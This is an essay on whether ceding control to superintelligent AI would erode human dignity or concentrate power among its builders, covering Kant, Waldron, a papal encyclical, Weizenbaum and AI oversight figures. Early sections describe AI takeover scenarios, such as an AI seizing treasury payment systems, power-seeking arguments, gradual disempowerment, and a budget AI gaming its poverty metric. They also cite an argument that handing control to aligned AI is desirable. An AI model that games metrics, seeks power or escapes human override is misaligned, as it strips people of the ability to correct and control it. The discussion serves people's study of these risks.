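# Human dignity and concentrated control in the governance of superintelligent machines

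## What handing control to superintelligent AI would involve

Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, including science, engineering, strategy, law, persuasion and administration. No existing system meets that definition, but several companies are trying to build one. Their efforts raise the political question of whether people should let machines govern if machines come to do it better than people do. Marshall (2026), in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, writes that the world is approaching a point where key decisions across global society could pass from humans to machines.

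This report examines two objections to handing control to superintelligent AI. One is that it would erode human dignity, even if the machines ruled well. The other is that it would divide humanity into the few who build or command the machines and the many who live under them.

Much of the worry about advanced AI has centred on alignment. An aligned AI has goals that match what it is meant to serve. Suppose a government asks an AI system to draw up a national budget that reduces child poverty. A misaligned system might learn to reduce the published poverty figure, say by steering money to families just below the official line and giving nothing to those far beneath it. An aligned system would try to reduce poverty itself. But alignment does not settle whose purposes the AI should serve. A budget system could faithfully serve the finance minister, the ruling party, the company that trained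 it or the citizens who pay the taxes, and be aligned in each case.

### Four ways to set a budget

The AI may only advise. For example, treasury officials ask it for revenue forecasts and ways to close a deficit, ministers choose an option, and parliament amends it and votes. People make the decision, but the line between advising and deciding is blurry, because whoever works out how to carry out an instruction decides much of its content. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people wrote software with help from Claude, the company's AI model. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. That split is often harmless in programming, but if ministers decided to cut health spending by 2% and left the details to an AI, it could end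 up choosing which hospitals close.

The AI could also make decisions itself while people keep a working override, which is the practical ability to stop, correct or replace it. For example, the AI might set a government's budget and move money between departments as tax receipts come in, while parliament could still reject the result. The override works only if someone notices bad allocations early enough to act and the treasury has staff who could write a budget without the AI.

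A country could have the same constitution and still be unable to use its override. Parliament might still vote on the budget, but the budget now consists of millions of linked adjustments that no committee can follow. The officials who used to draft budgets have retired, and rejecting the AI's version would stop pensions and nurses' pay within the week. So members vote yes every year, without anyone breaking a law. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that whole societies could slide into this position through small improvements in AI, with no sudden takeover. In their account, as AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and the state, people have less and less influence through means such as voting and consumer choice.

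A country could also hand over control deliberately. Parliament might make the AI's budget binding because politicians overspend before elections and the AI doesn't. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, defends such handovers, provided the AI is aligned. It argues that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, that an aligned system could do better on every count, and that refusing to hand over control could be a serious mistake. It also suggests that a handover could increase people's effective control of their situation, which is true only if control means getting the results one wants rather than being able to change one's mind.

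In the last arrangement, the AI seizes power. For example, it might take over the treasury's payment systems and defeat every attempt to take them back. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, Bales (2024) describes why some people expect this. Future systems may pursue goals, and almost any goal is easier to achieve with money, technology and influence, so a wide range of systems would have reason to acquire these. Bales doubts that AI will seek power insatiably but thinks the possibility is worth examining.

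Ceding control means letting AI make decisions that people can no longer reverse in practice. A country can cede control by choice, gradually without ever deciding to, or by losing a struggle. A country that uses AI as an adviser, or lets it make decisions subject to a working override, has not ceded control, however much of the work the AI does.

### How far things have gone by late 2026

AI research is the clearest case of work passing to machines. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI performs and how well people oversee it. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the figures, states that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. None of the work ran with full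 autonomy. On Anthropic's scale, the level just below full autonomy means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. Claude did the rating itself, which is a reason for caution about the exact share. Generous ratings would less easily explain the rise over six months, as long as Claude rated both months the same way.

Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions that its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) made in August, and found that an automated monitor had blocked roughly one in 47,000. Other monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week after the fact, and the roughly 50 with the highest priority go to a human reviewer. People at Anthropic can still stop Claude, but what they know about its conduct depends heavily on what automated monitors flag.

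Research is speeding up as a result. METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, estimates in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully retrace its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought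 they might already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research.

A doubling may sound modest. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why it isn't. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on the computing power that goes into training it, multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the whole to go twice as fast. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery goes with the square root of their product:

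rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experimental computing power)

If experimental computing power stays on its old trend, making discoveries two to three times as fast as before takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra guesses that at present it would take about ten times as much, because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic staff, when asked informally, put the figure at twelve times.

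Cotra estimates that if AI keeps speeding up AI research, the simplest extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes another extrapolation, by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. Both extrapolations assume trends that may not continue. But some recent forecasts have been too slow. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, now wants to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI helps to build its successors, and that society must have a say in how people use the technology.

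### What people could lose

Bales distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment, and they come apart in ways that matter for both objections.

*Domination*, for Bales, is illegitimate power over people. One person has power over another when they can get the other to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. This power can be benign, as when a good basketball coach has power over the players with their consent and for their benefit. *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's capacity to build decent daily lives, with food, shelter, friends and something worthwhile to do. *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. An AI that runs the public budget dominates citizens if it can direct their lives through taxes and benefits without having to answer to them. It incapacitates them if it diverts the money they need to live on. If people everywhere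 lose their say over what such systems fund, humanity is well on the way to disenfranchisement, even if everyone is well fed.

Bales shows that when AI gains power, people need not lose it. Power over others requires someone to be subject to it, but the power to do things does not. A researcher who cures a cancer gains wealth, for example, and the patients gain too. The usual argument that AI will seek power is about the power to do things, so concluding that humans will be disempowered takes further premises, which differ for each form of disempowerment.

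Domination requires the fewest conditions if, as the philosopher Philip Pettit holds, the mere ability to control people is enough for it. In this discussion, domination likewise means being subject to a power that could interfere in one's choices without one's control, whether or not it does. AI systems would plausibly have such power if they were capable and numerous enough and already controlled armies and economies. But they would use it only if they were strong enough to overpower people yet weak enough to profit from human labour or fear human resistance, a range Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. Force would also have to serve them better than trade. A system far above that range might have no reason to give anyone orders.

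Incapacitation depends mostly on how broad and long-term the AI's goals are. A system with one minute to advise on one stock trade needs few resources, but one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, indefinitely, might take the resources people live on, even if it didn't need people and they posed no threat to it. Such goals also make disenfranchisement more likely, though disenfranchised people could still live comfortably. Bales imagines humans keeping most of the Earth's resources and flourishing there while AI systems use the rest of the galaxy to build a civilisation in which humans have no voice.

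Bales concluded in 2024 that the most radical outcomes rest on strong and speculative assumptions. The events of 2026 have made the assumptions about capability easier to accept, but they are much weaker evidence that AI systems will have limitless goals.

Bales also mostly leaves aside whether disempowerment is bad. That may depend on whether the one losing control of a country to machines is a cruel dictator or a democracy. If AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, then once such a society existed, it might be just for the AI systems to have the larger share of influence. But Bales adds that this is no reason to think that outcome desirable while people are still deciding whether to create the systems.

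### The two objections

Throughout, Bales assumes AI that does not care whether people flourish. Both objections drop that assumption.

According to the objection from dignity, people who can no longer make or undo the decisions that govern their shared life lose their standing as equals whose judgement counts, even if an aligned superintelligence runs everything well and treats them well.

The objection from division is that somebody builds and commands the machines, so handing control to AI may mean handing it to a few companies and governments. Everyone else would then live under decisions they never agreed to, made by people they cannot remove. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, puts a version of this objection to Amodei, asking who should set the pace of AI development and whether the industry should police itself. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*,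 complains that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. Bales's categories don't capture this worry well. If one dictator ruled the world through obedient machines, humanity would not count as disenfranchised, because a human would still be deciding, even though nearly everyone would have lost their say.

Both objections are distinct from the fear of extinction that has driven much of the debate about extreme risks from AI, though they are related to it. Bales observes that many decisions now rest with people who care whether humanity survives, and that handing those decisions to indifferent machines would remove a safeguard. Machines that cared about human survival would reduce that danger. The dignity objection would remain even if the machines balanced the budget, funded the schools and caused no deaths,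 because it is entirely about citizens being unable to change any part of that budget. Better alignment may even strengthen the objection about the division of power, because a machine that reliably does what its commanders want is more useful for ruling everybody else.

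## What human dignity means

Whether AI rule could erode human dignity depends on what "dignity" means. Philosophers and churches often use the word for a worth that nobody can lose, which AI rule could not erode. But people also use it for a rank that others can grant or refuse, for a way of treating someone, and for a person's sense of their own value. An AI that no one can overrule may damage dignity in these other senses, even if it sets a country's budget well.

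### Worth and rank

Immanuel Kant gave the idea of worth its best-known form in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), by contrasting dignity with price. Anything with a price, such as skill, hard work, wit or a lively imagination, can be exchanged for an equivalent without loss, but whatever has dignity has no equivalent. A hospital can replace a slow radiologist with a faster one and be better off, but it can't kill one patient for organs that would save two others and count the result as a net gain of one life.

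Kant based dignity on the capacity for morality, the ability to recognise a moral law and act on it. A brilliant scientist has no more dignity than a forgetful clerk, because both have that capacity. Kant concluded that people must treat humanity, in themselves and in everyone else, always as an end and never merely as a means. On this view, a machine that outperformed everyone at everything might reduce the price of human skill to nothing, but it would not reduce human dignity. Kant also ascribed dignity to all rational beings, not only humans, so a machine with a real capacity for morality might have it too.

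In *Dignity, Rank, and Rights* (2012), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron starts from an older meaning of dignity, the rank of a noble or a bishop, which brought privileges with it. In 1606, for example, officers stopped the Countess of Rutland's coach in London and arrested her for debt. The Star Chamber ruled that they had no right to, because the law protected the nobility, though not commoners, from such arrests. Waldron argues that modern societies kept the idea of high rank and extended it to everyone. Like aristocrats in the past, ordinary people can now expect that officials will not strike them and that a court will hear their side before ruling against them.

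For Kant, dignity is a worth that people have whatever governments do. Waldron instead describes dignity as standing, a status in which others recognise and treat a person as an equal whose judgement counts. This status lasts only as long as laws and institutions uphold it, so a coup could abolish it within a week.

In the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (a papal letter on Church teaching), Pope Leo XIV (2026) distinguishes moral, social, existential and ontological dignity, four senses that the Vatican had explained in its declaration *Dignitas Infinita* (2024). Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom, so a man who cheats pensioners out of their savings damages his own. Social dignity depends on living conditions, and he would lack it if he were homeless. Existential dignity concerns whether he can experience his life as worth living, which illness or addiction might prevent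 even if he were rich. He has ontological dignity because he exists and, in the Church's view, because God created and loves him, so fraud, homelessness and addiction do not reduce it.

### What AI rule could take away

The dignity objection looks inconsistent at first. It relies on the idea that every person has a worth nothing can take away, but its conclusion is that handing control to AI would take that worth away. If dignity means worth, this conclusion is wrong, because a superintelligence could no more reduce people's worth than a slave owner could.

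Most people would agree that slavery harmed human dignity, even though slaves kept their worth. That worth is why enslaving them was wrong. Their owners took away their legal standing, decent treatment and sometimes their self-respect. The objection to AI rule needs the same structure, so the objector has to identify something that people are owed because of their worth and that AI rule would withhold.

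One possible meaning of dignity is self-respect. People who have no say in anything important may come to think of themselves as useless, even if everyone is polite to them. But this is a prediction about how people would feel, and it won't hold for everyone, because some citizens would be happy to stop thinking about matters like the budget.

Dignity could also mean being treated as someone to whom others must answer. A welfare office that stops a mother's payments without explanation treats her only as a case. With AI, though, it is unclear who is being disrespectful. An AI that feels no contempt may be less like an arrogant official than like a flood, which can destroy a family's home without insulting anyone. If there is an insult, it may come from the people who put the AI in charge without asking those it would govern.

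Standing avoids both difficulties because it concerns what people are entitled to do. Citizens who can no longer change the budget have lost an entitlement, even if they don't mind and nobody despises them. But equal worth doesn't obviously entitle people to a share in government. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant classed women, servants and apprentices as "passive citizens" with no vote, while holding that as human beings they had the same freedom and equality as everyone else. Most readers now think Kant was wrong about this, but an opponent of AI rule still has to explain why people's worth calls for a say in government as well as good government.

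Arguments about AI rule involve different senses of dignity. Complaints about automated decisions on benefits or parole are mostly about treatment. Three disputes concern standing: whether greater intelligence gives a right to rule, whether a benevolent superintelligence would still be a master, and whether the builders of AI may choose for everyone else. The fear that people would lose their sense of purpose concerns self-respect, and so what the Pope calls existential dignity.

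### The Pope on efficiency and power

Leo XIV signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on 15 May 2026, 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical on industrial labour that began modern Catholic social teaching. The new document covers work, war, schooling and truth as well as AI. The Pope credits technology with large improvements in how people live and does not treat it as an enemy. He worries about what a society gives up for efficiency and who ends up in charge.

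Much of the argument is based on two stories from the Bible. The builders of the Tower of Babel have one language, one technology and one direction, and Leo XIV sees their tower as the kind of project that "sacrifices human dignity for efficiency". In the other story, Nehemiah rebuilds the walls of Jerusalem after the Babylonian exile by calling the families together, giving each a stretch of wall and listening to their concerns. A single expert crew might have built a straighter wall, but the families would have had no part in it. That is close to the dignity objection, though the story is an imperfect example of self-government because Nehemiah allots the work, with the permission of a Persian king.

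Leo XIV observes that states used to guide innovation, but private and often transnational companies now drive it, with more resources than many governments. He quotes Pope Francis's warning that people with the knowledge and money to use new technologies have gained dominance over the rest of humanity. Most people watch from a distance and hope for the best. The encyclical's principles include subsidiarity, the Catholic teaching that larger bodies should not take over what smaller ones can do for themselves. Subsidiarity would count against an AI that took over decisions a town could make, even if the AI made them somewhat better.

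Pope Leo XIV wants regulation that upholds justice and curbs the distorting effects of technological power. But he thinks regulation isn't enough, and that societies also need to decide together where they want the technology to take them. He opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in war. Wagman (2026), in *Pope and Anthropic agree AI companies cannot govern alone*, summarises the demand as a call to disarm AI and regulate it in the service of humanity.

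Some AI developers welcomed the encyclical. According to Wagman, Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded at the launch that AI companies work under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing. Amodei has likewise said that the heads of AI companies should not be the ones to decide the technology's future. Three months after publication, McLellan (2026) reported in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical* that it was still gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers. Agreeing that companies shouldn't govern alone does not commit any company to giving anything up.

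Other readers disagreed about what sort of document the encyclical was. Cusack (2026), in *Reactions to Magnifica Humanitas reveal anxieties of the AI age*, collects responses ranging from a complaint in the New York Times that it was "disappointingly mild" to a near-apocalyptic reading in Forbes. First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?* predicted that orthodox Catholics would attack some muddy theology in it. The response most relevant to rule by AI came from the academics René Tapia and Asanga Welikala. Cusack reports that they think the encyclical is about whether people remain participants in political life or become passive objects, managed by systems too opaque to challenge. On that reading, the Pope is concerned with people's standing in political life, although that concern is founded on ontological dignity.

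The blogger Matt Yglesias called the foundation of the Pope's argument "superstitious mind/body dualism", though he granted that the Pope raised many good points about the risks. A reader who doesn't believe in souls may well reject the Church's explanation of why people have worth, but an argument from standing needs only the premise that people are equals, which Kant and Waldron reach in other ways.

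Writers on AI safety complained instead that Leo XIV does not discuss superintelligence. Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* points out that the Vatican did better in January 2025 with *Antiqua et Nova*, which covered catastrophic risk and artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Haggstrom, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, finds one of the Pope's arguments superficial "despite all the talk about human dignity". Haggstrom could forgive that for the sake of an alliance against reckless AI developers, but calls the silence on misaligned superintelligence bizarre. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTMH*, welcomed the moral clarity and agreed that people can steer AI and shouldn't leave its direction to the market, but also saw "central errors". Yuval Levin, cited in an essay from the Social Science Research Council, makes a related criticism that the Pope defines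 AI too narrowly to reckon with how far it could change the world. The essay itself calls for a deeper account of what being human involves.

These critics are mostly concerned about extinction and other catastrophes, but the omission also matters for the dignity objection. The Pope does not consider a superintelligence that governs well, so the encyclical offers principles that could support an argument that such rule would wrong people, but doesn't make that argument.

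### Measuring people against machines

People can start to value one another by output well before any machine governs them. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024), a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, blames the word "superhuman" for this. At a conference in September 2023, Vallor asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system with no empathy, moral intelligence or capacity for conscious self-reflection could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. The label makes sense only if being human mainly means solving problems. A nurse who sits with a dying patient for an hour solves no problem, so the value of that hour would not show up in a measure of speed and accuracy.

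Vallor thinks that enthusiasts and doomsayers spread the same ideology when they talk this way, and that it leads people to value human agency less. In Kant's terms, they confuse the price of certain skills with the worth of the person who has them. Vallor agrees with Bengio that putting unreliable AI into weapons or critical infrastructure is dangerous and that better governance is needed, but neither point depends on using the word.

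AI has become far more capable since 2024, but this does little harm to the argument, which never depended on machines being bad at their tasks. Vallor's claim that AI systems have no inner experience is more open to dispute, but the argument could survive without it, because a conscious machine's speed would still be a poor measure of a person. The argument's weaker step is the claim that using the word leads people to think less of human beings. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and nobody seems to think less of chess players as people. "Superintelligence" likewise refers only to better performance. It threatens people's standing once somebody infers that only the better performer's judgement should count.

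### The case against dignity

Some philosophers and scientists think that arguments like these would be clearer without the word "dignity". In *Dignity Is a Useless Concept* (2003), the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argues that doctors and lawyers who appeal to dignity either mean respect for persons, which includes obtaining consent, protecting confidentiality and avoiding discrimination, or are repeating a slogan. For example, critics say that medical students violate the dignity of the dead when they practise inserting breathing tubes on people who have just died. Macklin answers that a corpse has no autonomy to respect, and that the real issue is how the relatives feel. By the same reasoning, anyone who says that AI rule violates dignity could say instead that it ends self-government, without losing any meaning.

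The psychologist Steven Pinker went further in *The Stupidity of Dignity* (2008), an attack on a volume of essays from the US President's Council on Bioethics. Pinker complains that ideas of dignity vary with time, place and observer, and ridicules Leon Kass, the council's former chairman, for calling it undignified to lick an ice cream cone in public. He adds that repressive governments punish people in the name of dignity, usually that of a leader or a religion, and that people readily trade their dignity for other things, such as when they agree to a colonoscopy.

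Pinker's examples, such as the colonoscopy, mostly concern dignified bearing, so they show little about whether it is sensible to trade away standing. A colonoscopy patient loses only her composure, for half an hour. Her standing is intact throughout, because she agreed to the procedure, can tell the doctor to stop, and can complain afterwards. Her choice is therefore weak support for giving up political control over AI in return for a cure for cancer. A closer parallel would be a patient who signed away, for life, the right to refuse any procedure.

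Waldron's account also helps answer the charge that dignity is vague. Lawyers know roughly what follows from being a minor or a bankrupt, because each status comes with a list of rights, duties and restrictions. The name of the status also indicates why these belong together. For example, a citizen's rights to vote, to have a hearing and to be protected from degrading punishment all treat the citizen as an equal who can answer for their own conduct. Autonomy explains the right to vote well, but it explains less well why a degrading punishment is wrong when it restricts a prisoner no more than an ordinary one would.

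The political theorist Michael Rosen accepts much of the sceptics' history. In *Dignity* (2012), he separates several meanings of dignity that people regularly confuse, including rank, inner worth, dignified bearing and respectful treatment. But he thinks humiliation is a wrong of its own. Guards who make prisoners crawl wrong them in a way that goes beyond the pain and confinement, because they express the view that the prisoners are less than human. Rosen also takes the duty to the dead seriously. Most people think they should treat a corpse with dignity even if the dead person has no relatives to upset. Macklin's account doesn't easily explain that conviction, although a sceptic could reply that it is only a deep habit.

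The sceptics include Catholic postliberals as well as secular liberals. Terence Sweeney's essay *Dignity Denied* (Commonweal, 2026) criticises Catholic postliberals who dismiss dignity as an empty category. Sweeney answers them with the Church's own teaching and the appeals of vulnerable people. His argument from Church teaching will persuade only readers who accept the Church's authority.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts the concept of human dignity but denies that only unenhanced humans can have it. His paper *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) replies to writers, including Kass and Francis Fukuyama, who feared that using technology to enhance people would destroy human dignity. Bostrom argues that dignity depends on what a being is and what it could become, not on its ancestry, so enhanced people could have dignity without diminishing anyone else's. Leo XIV would disagree with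 much of this, because he rejects transhumanism (the project of using technology to overcome human limits) and sees human greatness partly in those limits.

Bostrom's view rules out one bad argument against AI rule, that machines must not govern because only humans matter. But it doesn't give machines a right to govern, just as a person's dignity doesn't give them a right to run their neighbour's house.

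### A patient nobody consults

Macklin's challenge suggests testing any argument from dignity by asking what the dignity claim forbids that concern for welfare or freedom would allow. If it forbids nothing more, the argument doesn't need the word "dignity".

Suppose a woman enters hospital with a failing heart. The staff are gentle and choose the best operation for her, and it works, but nobody asks what she wants. She cannot complain about her welfare, because she has done better than if she had chosen for herself. If freedom only means that nobody stops her from doing what she wants, she cannot complain about that either, since she would have agreed to the operation. But if freedom also includes deciding what happens to her own body, the staff have wronged her. So far, then, Macklin can explain the wrong as a failure to get consent, without appealing to dignity.

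Now suppose that the staff consult every other patient but skip this one, because she is a cleaner and they assume she has nothing useful to say. In another hospital, after an earthquake, the staff have no time to consult anyone. She gets the same operation in both hospitals and has no say in either, but only in the first do the staff rank her below other people. Dignity as standing captures this difference, which a tally of her welfare and freedom would miss. A sceptic could fairly call this discrimination or inequality instead, but that still concedes that there is a wrong here beyond the harm to her health and the limits on her choices.

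In a third version, the woman signs a form on arrival that asks the staff to decide everything. If she can withdraw it, nobody has wronged her, and people delegate decisions to experts all the time. If the form is permanent, she has still chosen freely, so anyone who objects must explain why that choice shouldn't bind her. Someone who appeals to dignity can answer that she would have placed herself under other people for good, and that her status as an equal is not hers to give up. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill reached a similar conclusion from freedom alone, arguing that the principle of freedom can't include a freedom to sell oneself into slavery.

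An AI that governed everyone without consulting anyone would rank no person below any other. To object to it on grounds of dignity, one would have to show that people lose standing by living under a machine, even when they all live under it equally. The case is easier to make if a few people command the AI, because they keep a say that everyone else has lost. A country that voted to cede control permanently could not take it back, and the decision would also bind the citizens who voted no and people not yet born.

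## Decisions about people made by machines

AI can raise questions about dignity without governing a country. Banks, employers and courts already use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. The best-known argument against leaving such decisions to machines came from Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written one of the first programs that people confided in.

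That program was ELIZA, from 1966. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, explains that ELIZA scanned what the user typed for keywords and applied a stock rule to turn the sentence into a reply. If someone complained about "everybody", it could ask who in particular they were thinking of. Its most famous script, DOCTOR, parodied a psychotherapist, because a therapist can plausibly pretend to know almost nothing about the world. Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it.

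### Weizenbaum's argument

Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum argued that people should keep computers away from certain decisions altogether. In outline, the argument runs:

1. Some choices about people, such as how to sentence an offender or treat a psychiatric patient, need human judgement.
2. Computers calculate but do not judge.
3. So computers should not make those choices.

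Just Tech's summary of the book *Computer Power and Human Reason* distinguishes deciding from choosing. Deciding is a computation that someone could program, while choosing takes judgement, which can include non-mathematical factors such as emotion. For example, a parole program might calculate from a prisoner's record that he has a 30% chance of reoffending, but the record doesn't determine whether that risk is a good enough reason to keep him from his dying mother.

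Weizenbaum conceded that computers might sometimes reach "correct" decisions in such cases, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation*, 2024). *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (Front Porch Republic, 2025) quotes a firmer statement from him, that however intelligent machines become, "there are some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans".

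### Which premise survives

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", reviewed Weizenbaum's book and took one of its main points to be that computers can't reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, denied having said so, and saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He argued that people learn what matters in human life by living one, whereas a computer gets its knowledge of the world differently, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human affairs. McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, gave people who are deaf and blind as a counterexample, since their experiences are very different from everyone else's but their view of the world ends up surprisingly similar.

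A deaf and blind person isn't a very good counterexample, because they still get hungry, have parents and will die. Today's language models are a better one. They never had a childhood, but they learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who did. In 2023, Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions on a public internet forum with doctors' answers. Health professionals who didn't know which was which preferred ChatGPT's answers 79% of the time and rated them as more empathetic. The doctors were answering strangers in their spare time, often briefly, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT was the better doctor. But AI has improved a great deal since then, and it now leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research, which takes plenty of judgement about what is worth trying.

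So if "computers do not judge" means that computers perform badly at tasks that take judgement, it is no longer a safe premise. Part of Weizenbaum's argument was always temporary. In another passage that Berry quotes, he reasons that since nobody *now* knows how to make computers wise, nobody ought *now* to give them tasks that demand wisdom, which leaves open what to do if somebody finds out how.

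It's unclear why a prisoner should care that an AI may only imitate judgement, without understanding, if it weighs his mother's illness as carefully as a good parole board would.

Weizenbaum made a better point in 1972, which Berry also quotes. He worried that once no human is responsible for "what the machine says", nobody has any basis for challenging it. A prisoner can ask a parole board for its reasons, appeal against them and complain to a newspaper, and the board's members may lose their jobs. This accountability depends on the law, not on the board being cleverer than a computer. A country could let software make parole decisions and still require a named official to answer to the prisoner for each one.

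Weizenbaum also worried about how people would come to see themselves. In his reply to McCarthy, he wrote that people are dehumanised whenever others treat them as less than a whole person. Surgeons, for example, spend years seeing patients mainly as objects to cut and sew, and many end up seeing everyone that way, including themselves. He feared that computer psychotherapy would encourage patients to regard themselves as mere objects, and thought that if it "cured" them, it would do so only in the sense that a lobotomy does.

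McCarthy preferred to say that a lobotomy doesn't cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. He also asked what would be immoral about trying to develop a computer psychiatrist if its makers tested it for efficacy and side effects like any other treatment. This is a strong reply, because if computer therapy makes patients think of themselves as objects, that is a side effect a good trial should detect. Weizenbaum's objection would then be a prediction about harm, which might turn out to be false.

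Of the premises, the first holds up best, provided it means that a person ought to make certain choices and answer for them. But on that reading it needs a defence that doesn't rely on computers being bad at something.

### Hibbard's reply

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Hibbard (2015) treats human dignity as a reason to build AI. He thinks dignity requires people to try to overcome their ignorance of the nature of existence, which they may never manage alone because human brains evolved to cope with their immediate surroundings.

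This could be true without affecting Weizenbaum's conclusion, since a country could use AI to do physics and still have human judges. Hibbard and Weizenbaum also mean different things by dignity. Hibbard means something like nobility of purpose, which humanity shows by seeking the truth, while Weizenbaum is concerned with how a person is treated by whoever is deciding about them.

Hibbard's own forecast also makes the reply less attractive. In the future he considers most likely, the most intelligent minds discuss humanity's prospects in languages that ordinary people don't have enough neurons to learn. Most people watch scientific discovery and benefit from it, but have no say in the future. If dignity lies in striving to understand the universe, watching a machine do it seems a poor substitute.

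Hibbard does want AI to take everyone's interests into account. His proposed system would learn to predict how each person would value any outcome, and would then choose actions by a formula that in simplified form is:

value of an outcome = (1/n) × Σ f(how person *i* values it)

Here n is the number of people, and f is a function that gives more weight to improvements for the least satisfied. Nobody counts for more because of wealth or office. But people contribute to the decision only by having values for the machine to predict. For example, the sum would include a prisoner's wish to go home whether or not anyone had let him express it.

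### Why procedure might matter

In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), the philosopher John Tasioulas criticises AI scientists who reduce ethics to predicting what people prefer and then satisfying as many preferences as possible. On that view, feeding Christians to lions might be justified if enough Romans enjoyed watching. Tasioulas proposes an approach in which there are many values, procedures matter as well as outcomes, and taking part in decisions is valuable in itself.

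Two of Tasioulas's examples show why procedure might matter more in some decisions than in others. A patient with a suspected tumour wants the most accurate diagnosis and may not care whether a doctor or a machine provides it. In criminal sentencing, however, Tasioulas thinks a robot judge would sacrifice the reciprocity between fellow citizens on which the rule of law depends, even if it were less biased and more consistent than a human judge. A human judge lives under the same laws as the defendant and could one day be tried under them, whereas a robot could not. The robot might also be unable to give reasons that the defendant could recognise as reasons for sending him to prison.

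Tasioulas also questions whether there is always a correct answer for the machine to find. Someone choosing a career may rightly think that teaching would suit them better than surgery, but there needn't be one career that is best for them overall. Sentencing may be similar, because mercy, deterrence and fairness to the victim can't be measured on a common scale. Two judges could then give different sentences without either being wrong, and some of what looks like random error would be reasonable disagreement.

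Differences in sentencing between judges are hard for a prisoner to accept. If one judge would give a burglar two years and another would give him three, the extra year depends on which courtroom was free. Tasioulas recognises this, and thinks a legal system has to balance judges' freedom to differ against treating like cases alike, with no guarantee that one balance is best.

The argument from participation is more general. Tasioulas imagines a government putting a happiness drug in the water supply. People would feel wonderful, but their lives wouldn't be going well in the way that matters, because they would have done nothing. Taking part in politics affirms that citizens are free and equal, whether or not it produces better laws. Dignity as standing has the same basis, and it gives Weizenbaum's first premise the support it needs. The argument works best for decisions that judge someone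 as a fellow citizen, such as a criminal verdict, and gives little reason to object to a machine reading an X-ray.

### Killing by machine

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, are the hardest test of Weizenbaum's view, because the decision can't be appealed afterwards. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on them in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. In that report and later papers, Heyns argued that a decision to kill should come from someone who understands what it means to take a life and can choose not to. In his view, a machine reduces its target to data, and the target has no one to plead with and so dies as an object, even if the laws of war permit the killing.

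Peter Asaro similarly argues in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that the law requires a person to consider each killing, in war as in a criminal trial. Rules can specify whom soldiers may kill, but soldiers still have to interpret the rules and decide whether each killing is justified.

George Orwell described having an enemy soldier in his sights during the Spanish Civil War and deciding not to shoot, though the laws of war would have allowed it. The man was running along a trench holding up his trousers with both hands, and Orwell could no longer see him as a Fascist, only as a fellow creature.

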